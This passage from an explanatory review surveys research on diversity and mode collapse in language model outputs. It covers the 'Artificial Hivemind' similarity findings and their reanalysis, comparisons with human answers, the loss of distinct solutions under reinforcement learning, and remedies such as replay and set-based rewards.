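A related measure is the chance that two randomly chosen answers belong to different groups, which equals 1 − Σp². Here it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34.

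Someone still has to decide which endings belong together, and a strict reader might count gold stickers and diamond stickers separately. Many studies avoid this decision by calculating the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. This takes little effort, but the similarity reflects topic, style and length as well as ideas.

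### The hivemind claim and its reanalysis

*Artificial Hivemind* reports a sampling experiment in which each model answered each of 100 open-ended queries 50 times. The main results cover 25 models. In 79% of cases, the answers that one model gave to one query had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers to the same query were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same self-help motto word for word. Answers to different queries had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

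The main example was a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot of their embeddings, the answers formed two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 models and collected 750 answers. Claude Fable 5 then labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by a long tail of rarer ideas. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 answers from the original experiment, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor rather than two clusters.

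This correction doesn't make the models look more original. The effective number of metaphors in the new answers was 6.23, but much of that came from five models that often listed several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river and the effective number was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so it is a poor guide to the others.

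A second criticism is that two answers can pass the 0.8 similarity threshold without sharing an idea. Answers to different queries have almost nothing in common, so any two answers on the same topic will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program separated the ideas.

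A smaller effect remains. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that 61.2% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The ratio is rough because the 61.2% may refer to averages over whole sets of answers instead of individual pairs.

Neither study compared the models with people. People might also choose the river, since the metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

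They also object to the conclusion that the remedy must come from training. They quote a passage from *Artificial Hivemind* that draws this conclusion, although another version of the paper treats training as one part of a broader solution. To test a remedy that needs no training, they reworded the prompt in five ways, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more spread out. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea also fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

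Prompting clearly raised measured variety, as Verbalized Sampling did in its own tests, but it may not have produced more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, which could be chance, and the labelling model failed to classify 39% to 45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, up from 20%. Nobody rated the quality of the answers to the reworded prompts.

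Three parts of the original claim are still supported. Models give similar answers to the same prompt, and the newer models' average similarity of 0.805 agrees with the original figures. One idea can dominate the answers, as the river does. The answers are also more alike than they would be if each pair expressed different ideas. The original evidence doesn't show that models are less varied than people, or that prompting can't help.

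### Comparisons with people

A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provided a human baseline. The study used 390 prompts in 13 languages. Each prompt had about three answers by different volunteers, and the researchers collected 50 more from each of 23 open-weight models.

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model | 0.857 |
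| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

The first row compares answers from a single model, whereas the human answers all come from different people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and the models' answers were still more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect similarity. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap in similarity between one model's answers and different people's answers hardly changed. They did not repeat this check for different models. They also did not group the answers by idea, so a shared style could explain part of the gap.

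Some of the smallest models' answers looked unusually varied in Japanese and Basque only because they were incoherent. Incoherent answers have little in common with each other, so studies that measure variety also need to check quality.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* compares the plots of stories written by humans and language models. It uses 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with two human stories, and has ten models write two stories per prompt. Annotators read a reference story and two others, then picked which of the two had a narrative closer to the reference. When a model had written the reference, they picked a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time.

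Even when a person had written the reference, the annotators judged a model's story closer to it than another person's story 73% of the time. This result comes from only 11 sets of stories, but an automated comparison with all ten models gave a similar figure of 69%. Models can come closer by writing something near the average human story, because an average is often closer to each person's story than those stories are to each other.

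*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88.3% of 20,000 stories from four models contained at least one of 11 words, including characters' names, places and professions. In the post-training data for OLMo 3, an open model, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories (3.9%) contained any of them, so the models can't simply be reproducing how often those words appear in such data.

### Lost errors and lost solutions

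In the earlier calculations, a starting model wrote the sticker ending 50% of the time, the bracelet ending 5% and the invalid ending 45%, which gave an effective number of endings of 2.35. Training with a KL penalty removed the invalid ending and left the other two with shares of 91% and 9%, so the effective number dropped to 1.36. The effective number of *valid* endings was already 1.36 before training, so the whole drop came from removing the invalid ending.

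In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) distinguish three ways a model's overall entropy can fall: it makes fewer errors, words the same solution in fewer ways, or stops using some correct solutions. Only the last removes a valid approach. They trained two sizes of Qwen on maths with six reinforcement learning methods and found that overall entropy did not predict accuracy. One method reduced entropy almost to zero, but the larger model solved 71% of the problems in one test. They ran each method only once at each size, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

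With puzzles, researchers can measure the loss of correct solutions separately. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several solutions. Its five problem types include graph colouring, algebra and short Python programs. A program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it uses, so different wordings of the same solution count once. The main measure is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. If a model spread its answers evenly over the six colourings of a triangle, the chance would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

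Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on each type of problem. Accuracy held or improved, but the chance that two correct answers differed fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in Python in more than one way. After training with one variant of GRPO, that number fell to as low as 22.

Larger models' outputs already varied little, and seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all had fewer than 1.5 effective solutions. On one set of 128 graph problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct colourings for every problem, but on average only 1.16 of the eight were different. Even 512 attempts in Python produced only one to four different solutions to problems that had several hundred on average. However, a model that has to solve a puzzle once does not need to vary its solution, so these results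 do not show that it would fail to do so when a user wanted alternatives.

### Practising every solution equally

Rare solutions seldom appear in a sampled group, so they seldom earn a reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues tackle this by storing one example of each correct solution the model finds. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues, but the model also practises the stored examples by minimising

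−(1/B) × Σ (log-probability of a stored example / its length in tokens),

where B is the number of solutions stored for that problem. A solution that the model found once gets as much practice as one that it found a thousand times.

This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, which led to collapse in the idealised analysis by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar. The equal weights work against collapse because, if the stored examples are equally long, this part of the objective is optimised when the model gives them all the same probability.

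This practice, called replay, raised both average accuracy and variety at three model sizes. The largest highlighted gain is for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Compared with the GRPO variant alone, the main method made this model 90% more likely to solve a problem within eight attempts and gave it 1.9 times as many effective solutions. That method also changes the underlying reinforcement learning, so replay does not account for the whole difference.

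In another test, the model was trained on stored solutions in proportion to how often it had found them. Average accuracy was about the same as with equal weighting, but variety was lower. Equal weighting therefore accounts for part of the gain in variety, but not for the gain in average accuracy. Storing solutions also adds variety, because the model keeps training on solutions it might otherwise stop finding.

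The extra solutions helped when d'Aliberti and colleagues removed an ingredient or a colour from a problem. Models trained with replay were more likely to have at least one answer among their first eight that still worked. But replay can only preserve solutions that the model finds.

### Rewarding a set of answers

Another approach is to have the model give several answers at once. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to reason once and then list K different answers. The reward is the number of listed answers that are in the answer key:

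reward = Σ 1[answer i is valid], for i from 1 to K.

A separate reward discourages duplicates. When a task has one valid answer, the model gets the reward if any of its K attempts is correct. When there are several, the reward increases with the number of valid answers it finds, whereas an ordinary reward gives no incentive to find more than one.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with three answers per question. Coverage measures the correct answers in a set, apparently as a share for medical diagnoses and as a count for programs. Top-answer accuracy uses the first answer in a list, or a random one when the model answered three separate times.

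| Task and training | Coverage | Top-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: trained on single answers | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Diagnosis: trained on single answers, prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Diagnosis: trained on sets | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Coding: trained on single answers | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Coding: trained on single answers, prompted for three | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Coding: trained on sets | 1.35 | 0.49 |

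On medical diagnosis, training on sets raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered top-answer accuracy from 0.50 to 0.42. The list format seems to have caused the loss, since accuracy fell just as far when the single-answer model had to list three diagnoses (middle row). On coding, both measures improved, and the model used less than half as many tokens to write three programs.

In the coding result, programs count as different if their structure differs. Puri and colleagues give an example of three programs that compare how many digits two numbers have. Two of them convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in whether they save the text first, so a reader looking for different approaches would count only two approaches.

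Ana's story would need a judge instead of an answer key, and a duplicate check that compares ideas. If it compared only wording, the model could list three sticker endings in different words and receive the full reward.

### Models that vary too much

More variety isn't always closer to what people write. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. When people are split 60:40 between stickers and a bracelet, two people's answers match 52% of the time. If a model is split 90:10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, for a ratio of 1.58. A model with an even split has a ratio of 0.96, so its answers are slightly more varied than people's.

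On three opinion surveys, three of the four models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their outputs were too narrow. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. For programming problems, where exact matches are rare, the experiment used the programs' average structural similarity instead. Outputs were too narrow for both Gemma models and too varied for both Qwen models, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

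Some of the extra variety in the models' programs may come from mistakes. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved all four models towards the human level of variety. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio on the surveys stayed within 10% of 1. With less data, fine-tuning sometimes made the outputs less varied. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Fine-tuning on only a few hundred human rewrites could therefore reduce a model's variety.

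### When variety is worth having

The value of variety depends on how many answers a reader sees. If 60% of readers prefer one of two endings and 40% prefer the other, a model that always writes the more popular ending gives 60% of readers their favourite, however many samples they see. A model that varies its endings 60:40 gives readers their favourite only 52% of the time when each sees one sample, but 76% of the time when each sees two separate samples. A list with one ending of each kind would include every reader's favourite.

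Variety also matters across stories written by different people. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser's 2024 finding that writing with AI improved individual stories but made them less varied as a collection. Each writer may be right to accept the model's suggestion, even if readers then see the same plot many times. This loss of variety can't be detected by measuring the quality of a single story.

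In other settings, an extra answer has little value or does harm. A patient needs the right diagnosis near the top of the list, and an unusual program may be slower or riskier even if it passes its tests. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that their count does not measure the value of an additional solution.

ModeBench's results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can narrow a model's valid answers, but its remedy may not work as well for stories. A puzzle's checker can detect whether two correct answers use the same solution, and all correct solutions earn the same reward. Stories differ in quality, and readers may disagree about which ones share an idea. If a program compared only their wording, the store would fill with paraphrases of the sticker ending. DARL's test of variety similarly counts a new wording as a new answer.

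Errors in judging validity would be more serious. If a judge accepted the ending in which the studio pierces the baby's ears, replay would store it and train the model on it as often as on each valid ending.
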